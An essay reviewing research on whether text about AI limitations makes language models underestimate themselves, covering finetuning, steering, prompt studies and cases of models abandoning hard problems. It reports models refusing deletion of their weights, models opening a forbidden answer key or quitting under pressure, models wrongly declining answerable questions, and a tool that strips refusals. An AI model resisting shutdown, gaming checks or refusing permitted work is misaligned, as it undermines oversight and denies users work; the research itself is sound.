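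Most AI discourse is in the third person, and the study has some evidence on whether that matters. The researchers also presented the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, as entries in a thought record that the model supposedly kept about itself, and as examples in a therapy worksheet. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22 points for the model's own replies, 17 for Sam's thoughts, 14 for the thought record and 11 for the worksheet. The order was the same in Qwen and Gemma. Sam's thoughts had more effect than the first-person record, so the effect seems to depend on whether the model produced the reactions as its own side of a conversation, rather than on whether they contained the word "I".

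Models trained on Sam's thoughts also changed their judgments about themselves and about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training. If beliefs about AI spread from one subject to another in the same way, a model could come to doubt itself after reading only about the failures of other systems. But the researchers used only the inventory for these comparisons, and did not test whether training on Sam's thoughts or on the worksheet made a model more likely to say "I don't know".

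Example conversations in post-training are closer to the most effective format than articles are, because the model learns to produce the assistant's replies as its own. Disclaimers in old chatbot transcripts might therefore lower a model's estimate of its own abilities more than a larger number of articles about chatbots would.

The training text in this study was also unusually consistent. When the researchers replaced some replies with ones expressing a different negative belief, the model's shift became less specific to the intended belief than when they used neutral replacements. AI discourse mixes praise, criticism and marketing, so its effect may be weaker for the same reason. The adapters were also the last stage of training, whereas a real assistant goes through long post-training after training on web text. The study did not test whether the belief would survive such post-training,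 or even a conversation in which the model kept getting things right.

Believing that it is incapable in general could make a model hesitant about everything, while believing that it cannot count letters should affect only a few tasks. The study does not separate one skill from another.

### Plain statements and documents

The training replies above were emotional reactions, whereas "I can't count letters" is a plain description. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested whether plain self-descriptions can change what a model chooses. The researchers trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. One version learned that it was its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and that it would end if they no longer existed anywhere. Other versions learned to identify with their running process, model family, goal or preferences.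 The researchers filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

When a maintainer then proposed to delete every copy of its weights, the first version refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Across all the versions and tests, 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. The statements recommended no action, but training on them changed what the models did. Similarly, a model trained to describe itself as unable to count might start declining to count, even without seeing any examples of declining. The analogy is imperfect because a model can test whether it counts correctly but can't easily check what "I" refers to. The statements in this experiment were also written as the model's own replies, which was the most effective format in the study of core beliefs.

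In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tried to make Google's Gemma 3 27B respond more calmly to failure. One of their methods was to finetune it on 15,172 generated documents about an invented field of study, which described failed attempts as a normal early part of any long effort. They then showed the original and finetuned models the same conversations, in which a user had rejected seven answers in a row, and gave them a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or quitting. The finetuned model misbehaved 39 percentage points less often.

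The same training made the model worse at correcting mistakes. When the researchers had it continue a solution to a school mathematics problem that contained a wrong step, it fixed the step 23 points less often than the original model. It also flagged 21% of correct solutions as needing a fix, up from 10%. This is one of the few cases in which a measurable skill declined after training on documents about how to regard failure. The documents were encouraging, so the decline doesn't fit a simple rule that encouragement improves performance. Learning to treat failure as normal may make a model less likely to fix errors, but finetuning on thousands of documents could also have damaged the skill regardless of their message. The result comes from a single training run.

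Jhaveri and colleagues had better results from training the model on 6,000 of its own correct solutions, accompanied by calm commentary, and 1,500 episodes in which it found and fixed an error. The model expressed less frustration when its answers were rejected and became slightly better at repairing wrong steps, but its accuracy on the mathematics problems did not change. Neutral commentary reduced frustration by a similar amount, so the calm tone probably did not cause the reduction.

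A model can also become much less self-critical with no apparent change in ability. Gemma is prone to breakdowns when users keep rejecting its answers, with replies such as "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) traced this habit mainly to post-training, since the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo were about equally likely to express distress. They then used only 280 pairs of replies to train Gemma to prefer calm replies to frustrated ones. Highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, while scores on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks did not fall.

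The self-criticism may still have been harmful. Benchmark questions usually come in a new conversation, whereas Gemma's frustration was low on the first turn and built up over several rejections. A fairer test would compare the two versions on solvable problems after a series of failures.

### Turning confidence up and down

Researchers can also change a model's confidence without training by steering it, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity as it runs. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a team led by Google DeepMind's Dharshan Kumaran computed a pattern for Gemma 3 27B by subtracting its average activity on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model answered 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. One of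 the four answers was always correct, though the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer.

| Steering | Declined | Accuracy when it answered | Correct out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | about 20% |
| Strongest high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | about 50% |

The last column is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those questions. The more confident model got two and a half times as many questions right, mostly because it attempted more of them. If steering changed only its willingness to answer, it got about half of the extra questions right, twice the rate expected from guessing. The models trained to feel incapable showed the same pattern, but the effect was much smaller.

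The researchers picked the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the model's best answer with the probability of its declining. Steering with the resulting pattern could therefore push the model directly towards or away from declining, as well as change its estimate of how likely it is to be right.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* describes evidence that some models refuse by default and answer only when internal features mark the subject as familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identified a feature for unfamiliar subjects in the small model Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse nearly every question about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player.

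Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended on pushing the feature far beyond its normal range. Within that range, changing the feature barely affected how often the model declined to answer. Steering can show that a model would stop answering if its sense of familiarity collapsed, but not that the model normally uses this feature to decide. This objection applies less to the confidence experiment, where the added pattern was at most 6% as large as the activity it modified, compared with about twice as large in the earlier work.

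More confidence doesn't always improve a model. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a pattern in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Steering the model to act as if things were going well made it less likely to correct itself. An overconfident model may leave its mistakes uncorrected, so removing every discouraging sentence from training data would not necessarily produce the most accurate model.

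### Declining without self-doubt

A model can withhold correct answers even if it doesn't have a low opinion of its abilities. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models finetuned to decline questions when they lacked the information to answer. Each question came with retrieved documents, but the models could also answer from their own knowledge. After finetuning, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a larger one. The smaller model declined 395 answerable questions, 43% of which it had answered correctly before finetuning.

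These models had learned to decline whenever the documents did not contain the answer. A low score alone would not distinguish models following this rule about evidence from models that had learned to think they were incapable. The models' own explanations might not help much either. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models declined when "Unknown" was an option but answered correctly about 66% of the time without it, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked why they had declined, the models called the question unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases and almost never cited a lack of ability.

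Training could also affect a model in ways that no single test score shows. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) adapted a classic experiment on learned helplessness, in which some dogs could stop a shock and others received the same shocks with no control over them. Two copies of one language model received identical rewards in a game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. The difference may come from what it learned by having control, rather than from harm to the other copy, and the experiment included no claims about ability. Still, the missing experiment, which would train models on discouraging or neutral text, could similarly measure how quickly they learn something new afterward, as well as how well they perform at first.

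## Does telling a model that it is weak or strong change its score?

Joshi, Sharma and colleagues tested five leading models in *Sticks and Stones* (ICML 2026) and found that praise and threats led to almost exactly the same accuracy. Earlier studies reported large gains from encouraging or stressful prompts, but many used few questions. These prompts also give the model different information, so the same change in score can mean different things.

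| What the prompt contains | Example | Why the score might change |
|---|---|---|
| A role | "You are an expert in math." | The model imitates a character |
| Praise or criticism | "You are highly intelligent." | The model responds to the user's opinion of it |
| Emotional pressure | "This is critical for my career." | The model responds to the stakes or the user's mood |
| A factual claim about AI | "Language models cannot do arithmetic." | The model accepts the claim and applies it to itself |

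Only the factual claim tests the hypothesis directly. A novice is expected to make mistakes, so a model given that role may score lower just because it followed the prompt. Criticism is closer to a direct test, but it concerns one model's work, whereas AI discourse mostly describes language models in general. Experiments with roles, criticism and pressure are still useful because they show how much a few words in a prompt can change a score and how large a test must be to detect the change.

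### Early claims

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) trace the trend of giving models expert roles to the months after ChatGPT's release, when a popular Reddit guide recommended starting prompts with "Act as a" followed by a role. They found 21 papers that used roles to improve performance, 15 of which tested only OpenAI models.

Emotional prompts became popular in 2023 with EmotionPrompt, a method that adds sentences such as "This is critical for my career". It reportedly raised accuracy by 8% to 115%. *NegativePrompt* (2024) reported gains from unpleasant sentences, including one about feeling jealous of people who had finished their tasks. If pleasant and unpleasant sentences both help, the gains may not come from the emotion.

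Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested the effect of flattery on three open models, using up to 100 school mathematics problems. They built 60 system messages from parts such as "You are as smart as ChatGPT" and "This will be fun!". When Mistral-7B reasoned step by step, it averaged 40% across the messages, compared with 35% with no message. But when Llama2-70B answered directly, none of the messages improved its score. The researchers concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend".

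They also had the models search for better prompts. One of the best prompts for Llama2-70B was a request for help steering a ship through turbulence, with an answer that began "Captain's Log". The model did well on mathematics with this prompt, which didn't mention mathematical ability. A higher score after "You are highly intelligent" therefore doesn't show that the model has become more confident.

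In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some guessed that it had learned from its training text that people put off work before the holidays. Like the hypothesis about AI limitations, this "winter break hypothesis" supposes that a model applies a description in its training text to itself. A developer, Rob Lynch, told GPT-4 Turbo that it was either May or December and collected 477 answers for each month. According to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the December answers 4,086, about 5% fewer.

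The researcher Ian Arawjo objected that Lynch's statistical test assumed answer lengths followed a bell curve. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo found no significant difference with a more suitable test. Science Times (2023) quotes Arawjo as saying the effect still could not be reproduced with a sample of 240. The failed reproduction is the stronger objection, because the shape of the distribution matters little when comparing averages of hundreds of answers. If Arawjo collected 240 answers per month and the effect was as large as Lynch measured, the test had about a 95% chance of detecting it. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven". Even a real effect on the length of answers would be weak evidence about their accuracy.

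### Why small tests mislead

A test score is an estimate, and its standard error describes how much it typically varies by chance. If a model answers a share p of questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The same model could easily score 64% on one set of 50 questions and 76% on another. When researchers compare two prompts on separate sets of 50 questions, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 9 points.

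In *Let My Crush See Me*, Udandarao told Llama 3.1 70B that its crush was secretly watching and asked for its best effort. On 50 school mathematics problems, its score rose from 54% to 68%, a gain of seven questions. On 20 science questions, its score rose from 5% to 10%, or from one correct answer to two.

Udandarao used the same questions for both prompts, which makes the comparison more informative. Some questions are easy or too hard with any prompt, so only those whose result changes provide evidence. If the crush prompt corrected seven mathematics answers and spoiled none, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it corrected twelve and spoiled five, the net gain would also be seven, but the probability would be about 14%. Udandarao reports only the totals, which fit either case.

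The benefit of pairing depends on ρ, the correlation between a model's results on the same question with the two prompts. If accuracy is about p with both prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n).

With separate sets of questions, ρ is zero, and researchers would need about 8,200 questions for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect when accuracy is around 70%. If they used the same questions for both prompts and ρ was 0.8, they would need only about 1,650.

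Small samples can't explain all of Udandarao's results. On the full set of logic questions, the crush prompt raised the score from 87.6% to 99.6%. But asking the model to think step by step raised it to 100%, so the crush prompt may have worked by leading the model to write out its reasoning. On questions about cause and effect, the crush prompt lowered the score from 74% to 60%. With a version of the prompt that also called it "an exceptionally capable AI", the model scored 54% on mathematics, the same as with the neutral prompt.

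### Larger tests of emotional pressure

Joshi and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. Two theories predicted opposite effects of tone. Praise might make models less accurate if they are sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear, while threats might do so if models imitate people under stress. The researchers set four hypotheses in advance, the main one comparing positive with negative prompts. They then ran 12,000 trials with positive prompts, 12,000 with negative ones and 4,000 with neutral ones, using four reasoning benchmarks and three levels of emotional intensity.

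With neutral prompts, the models answered 88.9% of questions correctly. Accuracy with positive and negative prompts differed by 0.04 points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to +0.42). Joshi and colleagues note that earlier studies had reported effects of 2 to 5 points on similar tasks. They also found that the EmotionPrompt estimates came from 13 to 20 items, whereas they used at least 200 per condition.

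The researchers' confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.19 points. The standard error would have been about 0.43 points if they had treated the positive and negative trials as unrelated instead of pairing them, so pairing improved precision about as much as having five times as many questions.

Both kinds of emotional prompt scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, or about 6% after correcting for the number of hypotheses, so the evidence is only suggestive. After seeing the main results, the researchers also tested an irrelevant but unemotional sentence. The results were consistent with any irrelevant text being slightly distracting, though this unplanned control is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. Still, a test of "Language models cannot do this" should compare it with a neutral sentence of similar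 length, rather than with no sentence, so that distraction isn't mistaken for discouragement.

Accuracy with neutral prompts was near 89%, so other prompts could lower scores much more than they could raise them, and a large loss from threats would have been easy to see. But an average over five models could hide a gain in one and a loss in another. Models may also respond differently on tasks they can give up on, such as open research problems, because encouragement could affect how long they keep trying.

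Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, found similarly small effects in three open models. They put a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy hardly changed on school mathematics and medical questions but varied more on questions about social situations. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference, and sentences written by people gave the same overall pattern as ones written by GPT-4o.

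Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which improved accuracy more reliably than using one emotion throughout. Emotional wording can therefore change individual answers even when the average stays the same. But any rewording can change some answers, so the program might have done just as well choosing among six unemotional rewordings. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* graded answers for qualities such as depth and creativity as well as accuracy, and found that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable.

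### Criticism and self-rated ability

In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues come closer to testing the hypothesis because they measured self-assessment as well as accuracy. They wrote six encouraging, six provocative and six critical sentences. On correct answers, for example, the encouraging sentence expressed appreciation, the provocative one was "Show me the right answer", and the critical one was "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." They tested them on GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, which are all now several generations old.

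Criticism lowered GPT-3.5's ratings of its own ability, while encouragement kept them steadily high. But its average score across nine difficult tasks was higher with every kind of added sentence, including criticism, than with none, as the first column of figures below shows.

| Sentence added for GPT-3.5 | Average on nine tasks | Average without the object-tracking task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 61.1% |
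| Encouraging | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Provocative | 58.4% | 60.6% |
| Critical | 58.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the apparent benefit came from one task, tracking seven objects as they changed places. The model's score on that task rose from 20% to between 33% and 41%. Without it, critical sentences barely changed the average, provocative ones lowered it slightly, and encouraging ones raised it by about 2 points. The baseline was the original prompt without a neutral sentence added, so even the remaining gain could come from adding any text at all.

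The critical sentence that lowered GPT-3.5's self-ratings the most was also among the worst for its accuracy. That fits the hypothesis, but it is only one of 18 sentences, and it could have lowered both for different reasons. Criticism in general lowered the self-ratings but left average accuracy about the same. Similarly, the models that Wu and colleagues trained to think they were incapable kept most of their factual knowledge but expressed less confidence.

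Criticism may also affect whether a model finishes a task. On harder problems, Chen and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 respond to criticism by analyzing the question without giving a final answer. A benchmark would mark such a response wrong even if the analysis was correct. These were selected examples, so they don't show how often this happened.

### Expert and novice roles

Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned roles to nine open models and tested them on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all. Expert roles improved the score or made no significant difference on 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and how specialized the expert was. Llama 3.1 70B had the best results, improving on 37% of tasks and never getting significantly worse when it played an expert in a fairly specific field. When Gemma 2 27B played a very narrow expert, it got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved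 on. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in other studies, including one where expert roles hurt performance on questions that required recalling knowledge.

The researchers also gave models roles with different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. If models imitated these roles faithfully, their scores should have risen with education. To check this, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation,

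τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs.

Six levels of education form 15 pairs. If 12 pairs were in the expected order and 3 were reversed, τ would be 0.6. A τ of 1 would mean that every pair was in the expected order, and 0 would mean no overall pattern. Education had inconsistent or negligible effects on many tasks, so calling a model uneducated does not reliably lower its score.

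Details unrelated to ability sometimes had large effects. When the researchers gave models a name or a favorite color and recorded the worst result among the alternatives, scores fell by almost 30 points in the most extreme case. Choosing the worst of several results exaggerates the typical effect, but every task had at least 200 questions, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be chance. If "Your favorite color is green" can lower a score, a drop after "You are uneducated" doesn't prove that the model responded to the claim about education. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their methods for reducing this sensitivity worked only for the largest and most capable models.

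Xu and colleagues found that playing an expert or a layperson changed models' confidence but not their accuracy. However, they used different prompts to measure the two. To measure accuracy, they told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4o that it was the expert or layperson. To measure confidence, they described someone called A and asked how many of the ten questions A would get right. The models were therefore predicting another person's score, and it is reasonable to expect a layperson to do badly on expert-level physics.

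The same study's experiments with race, gender and age are better evidence, because their prompts used "you" for both the answers and the estimates. Llama 3 and Claude 3 underestimated their accuracy for every group, and did so more when they played women than when they played men, and more for people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for those in between. GPT-4o's estimates were more even across groups. Accuracy changed very little. The researchers suggest that models learn from their training data to associate some groups with high or low performance. Text about AI could similarly lower a model's stated confidence without making its answers less accurate. But the models had to choose an option for every question, so the study couldn't show whether the roles made them less willing to answer.

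### Imitating a weak student

A model can score lower because it was instructed to. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to act as a middle school student who was bad at mathematics. The prompt included a list of the student's difficulties, such as careless mistakes and low confidence, and instructions to make realistic errors. Each model answered 100 school mathematics problems three times. In another condition, the researchers asked the model to check whether its answer suited the student and then revise it. The table shows five of the models.

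| Model | No role | Weak student | Weak student, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The revision step lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by another 47 points. The model changed right answers to wrong ones because the role called for mistakes, not because it had become less confident in its arithmetic. The prompt instructed models to label each sign of weakness as they wrote it, for instance by marking a wrong sum as a miscalculation. A model that labels its own mistake this way can probably detect that the sum is wrong.

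OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, produced clearly different reasoning when playing a weak student than when playing a strong one, but its accuracy was 99% in both roles. How hesitant it sounded was therefore a poor guide to its ability.

In early trials, Senthil Kumar and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt saying that the student was below average at mathematics, and the models gave the same output as for an above-average student. Scores fell only with the longer prompt, which described specific difficulties and asked for errors. This suggests a plain statement of weakness does little unless the prompt also makes clear that the model should fail.

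Newer models also have difficulty imitating weakness accurately. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that models prompted to play a student sometimes solve problems beyond the student's level and sometimes fail problems the student would solve. GPT-5.4 made both errors when imitating chess students. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that models still perform well when told to simulate struggling students.

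Changing the prompt's instructions can help distinguish imitation from belief. A model that is imitating a weak student should do well again once the user tells it to drop the role and answer correctly. A model that believes it is weak should still predict that it will fail, turn down bets on its own success, and perhaps ask for a calculator. The two are harder to distinguish if the model thinks that the Assistant itself is bad at arithmetic, because the prompt hasn't told it to play a weak character and so it has no obvious role to drop.

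### Do models believe what their prompts say?

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* put false facts in the system prompt of an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, and asked it questions that depended on them. It counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. This happened in 9% of responses to simple questions. When the model went along with a false fact, it nearly always cited the prompt.

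They also translated activity in the model's middle layers into words and measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. The model could therefore act on a claim while representing it internally as false.

Training made the model much more likely to accept what its prompt said. The researchers finetuned it on documents that treated thousands of false facts as true, and stated each fact in the prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model showed belief in 86% of responses about new false facts. The model's internal signs that these facts were false also fell to about the level seen for true facts. Its scores on three standard benchmarks changed no more than expected by chance.

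A model might accept a claim about AI's weaknesses more readily than most of these facts, because the claim fits much of what people have written. But the trained model was less likely to adopt claims about events after its training data ended, and it tended to attribute them to the prompt. "Tests this year found that models like you fail at this task" is one such claim. If a sentence like that has no effect, the model may just not believe it.

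### Testing the claim directly

None of the experiments above tested a factual claim about what language models can do. A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could put one of these sentences before the same set of letter-counting questions:

- Language models usually get questions like these wrong.
- Language models usually get questions like these right.
- People usually get questions like these wrong.
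- Questions like these often appear in puzzle books.

The sentence about people is a control, because any statement that a task is hard can act as a warning. A model that reads "Language models usually get questions like these wrong" might spell out each word more carefully and do better. If the sentences about language models and people have the same effect, the model is probably responding to being told the task is hard. If only the one about language models lowers the score, the model is more likely applying the claim to itself. The puzzle-book sentence measures the effect of adding any text at all.

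Experiments that tell a model it is weak or strong should also have it predict its success, give it the option to decline, and then have it answer every question, as in the missing experiment on training text. Ordinary benchmarks could miss the most likely effect, a greater tendency to give up. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a single sentence expressing incapability made models much more willing to give up on hard problems.

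Running the same test on the model trained to accept facts from its prompt would better approximate the effect of training text. Researchers could change the claim about the model's abilities between tests without training a new copy, then compare its answers to the same questions. The results would be meaningful only if the model believed the claim firmly enough, so researchers should first check that it predicts a lower score for itself and stops mentioning the prompt as the source.

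## Do models give up on hard problems because they expect to fail?

A model must answer most benchmark questions, but it can stop working on an open research problem at any point. In 2026, Anthropic described two projects in which Claude doubted that it could make progress, a person told it to keep working, and it then found something new. Claude was too pessimistic both times. The cause of its pessimism is harder to establish, because it could have come from discouraging writing about famous problems as well as from discouraging writing about AI. Claude also did much more work after the encouragement, which could explain its success even if its beliefs didn't change.

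### The cases from July and August

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The result doesn't threaten the full cipher. At first Claude would not engage with the task because it considered progress impossible. In one early message, it wrote that "there's nothing easy to find; this is the most-studied block cipher in existence."

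The researcher in charge replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and that they needed a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own setup with an instruction to search for new ideas, and it found some. The researcher moved it to a harder version of the problem and sent three more substantive messages. The first compared Claude to a top researcher and asked for new attacks, because it was still looking for simple ones. The second turned down Claude's proposal to switch to a different cipher. The third asked for hard results instead of easy ones. Three days later, Claude had its key idea. By the time it had refined the attack, it had written a billion tokens, which cost about $100,000.

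Given how much work the result took, Claude may have been right that there was nothing easy to find, but it was wrong to treat this as a reason to stop. Only some of the researcher's messages were about Claude's abilities. In the rest, the researcher told it which problem to work on and what kind of result would count.

The August case began with a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Sumner's later messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself".

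When first encouraged this way, Claude replied that confidence doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. When pressed further, it agreed to make a full effort and report honestly on whatever survived checking. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. The two sessions took 31 million output tokens. Anthropic used similar encouragement in a prompt that helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem.

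Anthropic suggests that Claude was skeptical of its finding "possibly because it has learned from its training" how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. This is close to the hypothesis about AI discourse, but it is a guess about one case, and it doesn't separate the effect of text about open problems from that of text about AI limitations. Claude had also just seen 650 of its ideas fail, which was reason to doubt the next one regardless of what it had learned in training.

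In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI used the initial prompt to tell the model not to dismiss the problem as unlikely to be solved just because it was still open. OpenAI also told it to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before "even thinking of returning or giving up". OpenAI evidently expected the model to give up early, but the article includes no run without these instructions.

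### The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. According to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge guided the mathematics by choosing to combine two quite different ideas and steering the work towards the right setting for them, after which Claude took the lead. The quoted passages contain no prompts and don't mention encouragement, so they don't show whether Claude needed any.

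Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported in August that Claude had quickly given up on the hypothesis. The November proof doesn't establish that Claude gave up too soon, because the proof drew on new ideas and a mathematician's direction. Without them, Claude might have failed in August however long it worked. A model underestimates itself only if it could have succeeded with the help and resources it had at the time.

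### Did models fail the Tower of Hanoi or decline to write it out?

Goedecke, who blogs about software and AI, argues in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (2026) that models' beliefs about their own capabilities often limit what they achieve. Goedecke traces the problem back to simpler tasks, including one at the center of a 2025 dispute.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Apple researchers, argued that reasoning models could not reliably solve the puzzle with more than eight disks.

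Goedecke replies that the models were declining to write the solution out. DeepSeek-R1, for example, noted that ten disks would take 1,023 moves and then wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". Another common reply is that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. A third possibility is that the models would have made a mistake along the way. The table gives a rough idea of when each explanation is plausible, assuming that each move takes 10 tokens to write and that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

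| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 | almost zero |

A model that could write 64,000 tokens would have room for the ten-disk solution, unless it had already used most of them on reasoning, but it could not fit the 15-disk solution. Output limits therefore explain failures on the longest puzzles better than they explain failures just past eight disks.

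DeepSeek-R1 was wrong that writing 1,023 moves is impossible. But a model with the accuracy assumed in the table would fail the ten-disk puzzle about two-thirds of the time, so it would be right to expect failure. Under the earlier rule linking estimates to attempts, declining could be the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one.

Goedecke also tried removing the reluctance with Heretic, a tool that edits a model to suppress its tendency to refuse requests. After the edit, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters readily attempted the eight-disk puzzle but went wrong about halfway through. In that small model, at least, removing the reluctance was not enough, because the model also lacked the skill.

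Models have since become more willing to do long, repetitive tasks. Goedecke reports that they now reliably count to 100 in English and French. It is harder to tell whether they are more willing to solve the Tower of Hanoi by hand, because they now tend to write a short program that generates the moves, and GPT-5.6 Sol is difficult to persuade to do otherwise. Goedecke also concedes that a model that declines may have some awareness of its output limit, in which case its refusal would partly reflect a real constraint.

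Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a model positions from the middle of a solution and asking only for the next move. To have an even chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle, the model would need to get about 99.93% of moves right. A model that reached that accuracy but refused to write the full list, despite having enough room, would be underestimating its ability.

Goedecke expects models' pessimism to fade as reports of AI discoveries enter training data, and predicts that discoveries would speed up even if capabilities stalled. If that is right, newer models should need less encouragement on problems of similar fame and difficulty. But their skills will probably improve too, so a fair test would also have to measure how well they perform when made to continue.

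### The reputation of the problem

Claude's explanation in the cryptography case was that many people had studied the cipher, which is a claim about the problem and not about AI.

The Riemann hypothesis had an especially discouraging reputation. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, published before the proof, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen." Mowshowitz notes that just before the proof was announced, a forecasting site still expected it around 2035. When asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Since human forecasters were also far too pessimistic, we don't need training text about AI to explain Claude's low forecast.

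A problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people too. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once others consider it hard, which helps keep it unsolved. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was short and mostly combined existing methods. If AI systems are good at finding easy solutions that people have overlooked, people's failure to solve a problem is weaker evidence about what a model can do than it appears.

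Some training data discusses both AI and open problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (February 2026) tested a model on one solved problem and one open one. The model did not solve the open problem, and an expert approved of its decision not to claim a solution. The researchers called the lack of new insight "expected given the open nature of the problem", but also described it as evidence of a fundamental constraint on language models. A later model trained on this paper could learn that open problems are hard, that AI can't solve them, and that it should admit defeat when given one. Five months after the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, another open problem in graph theory.

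To separate these influences, researchers could present the same open problem either under its usual name or rewritten in unfamiliar notation as an ordinary exercise. If the model works longer on the disguised version, the problem's reputation was making it give up sooner. They could also ask the model to estimate its own chance of success and that of a strong human team with the same time and tools. If text about AI is the main cause, the model should be much more pessimistic about itself than about the humans, even when it is equally capable. A model could recognize a disguised problem, so the researchers should ask afterwards whether it did.

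### Do models also stop early on ordinary tasks?

Models often stop early on ordinary work as well as on famous problems and tasks that people say AI can't do, so this pattern doesn't clearly support the idea that they give up because they expect to fail.

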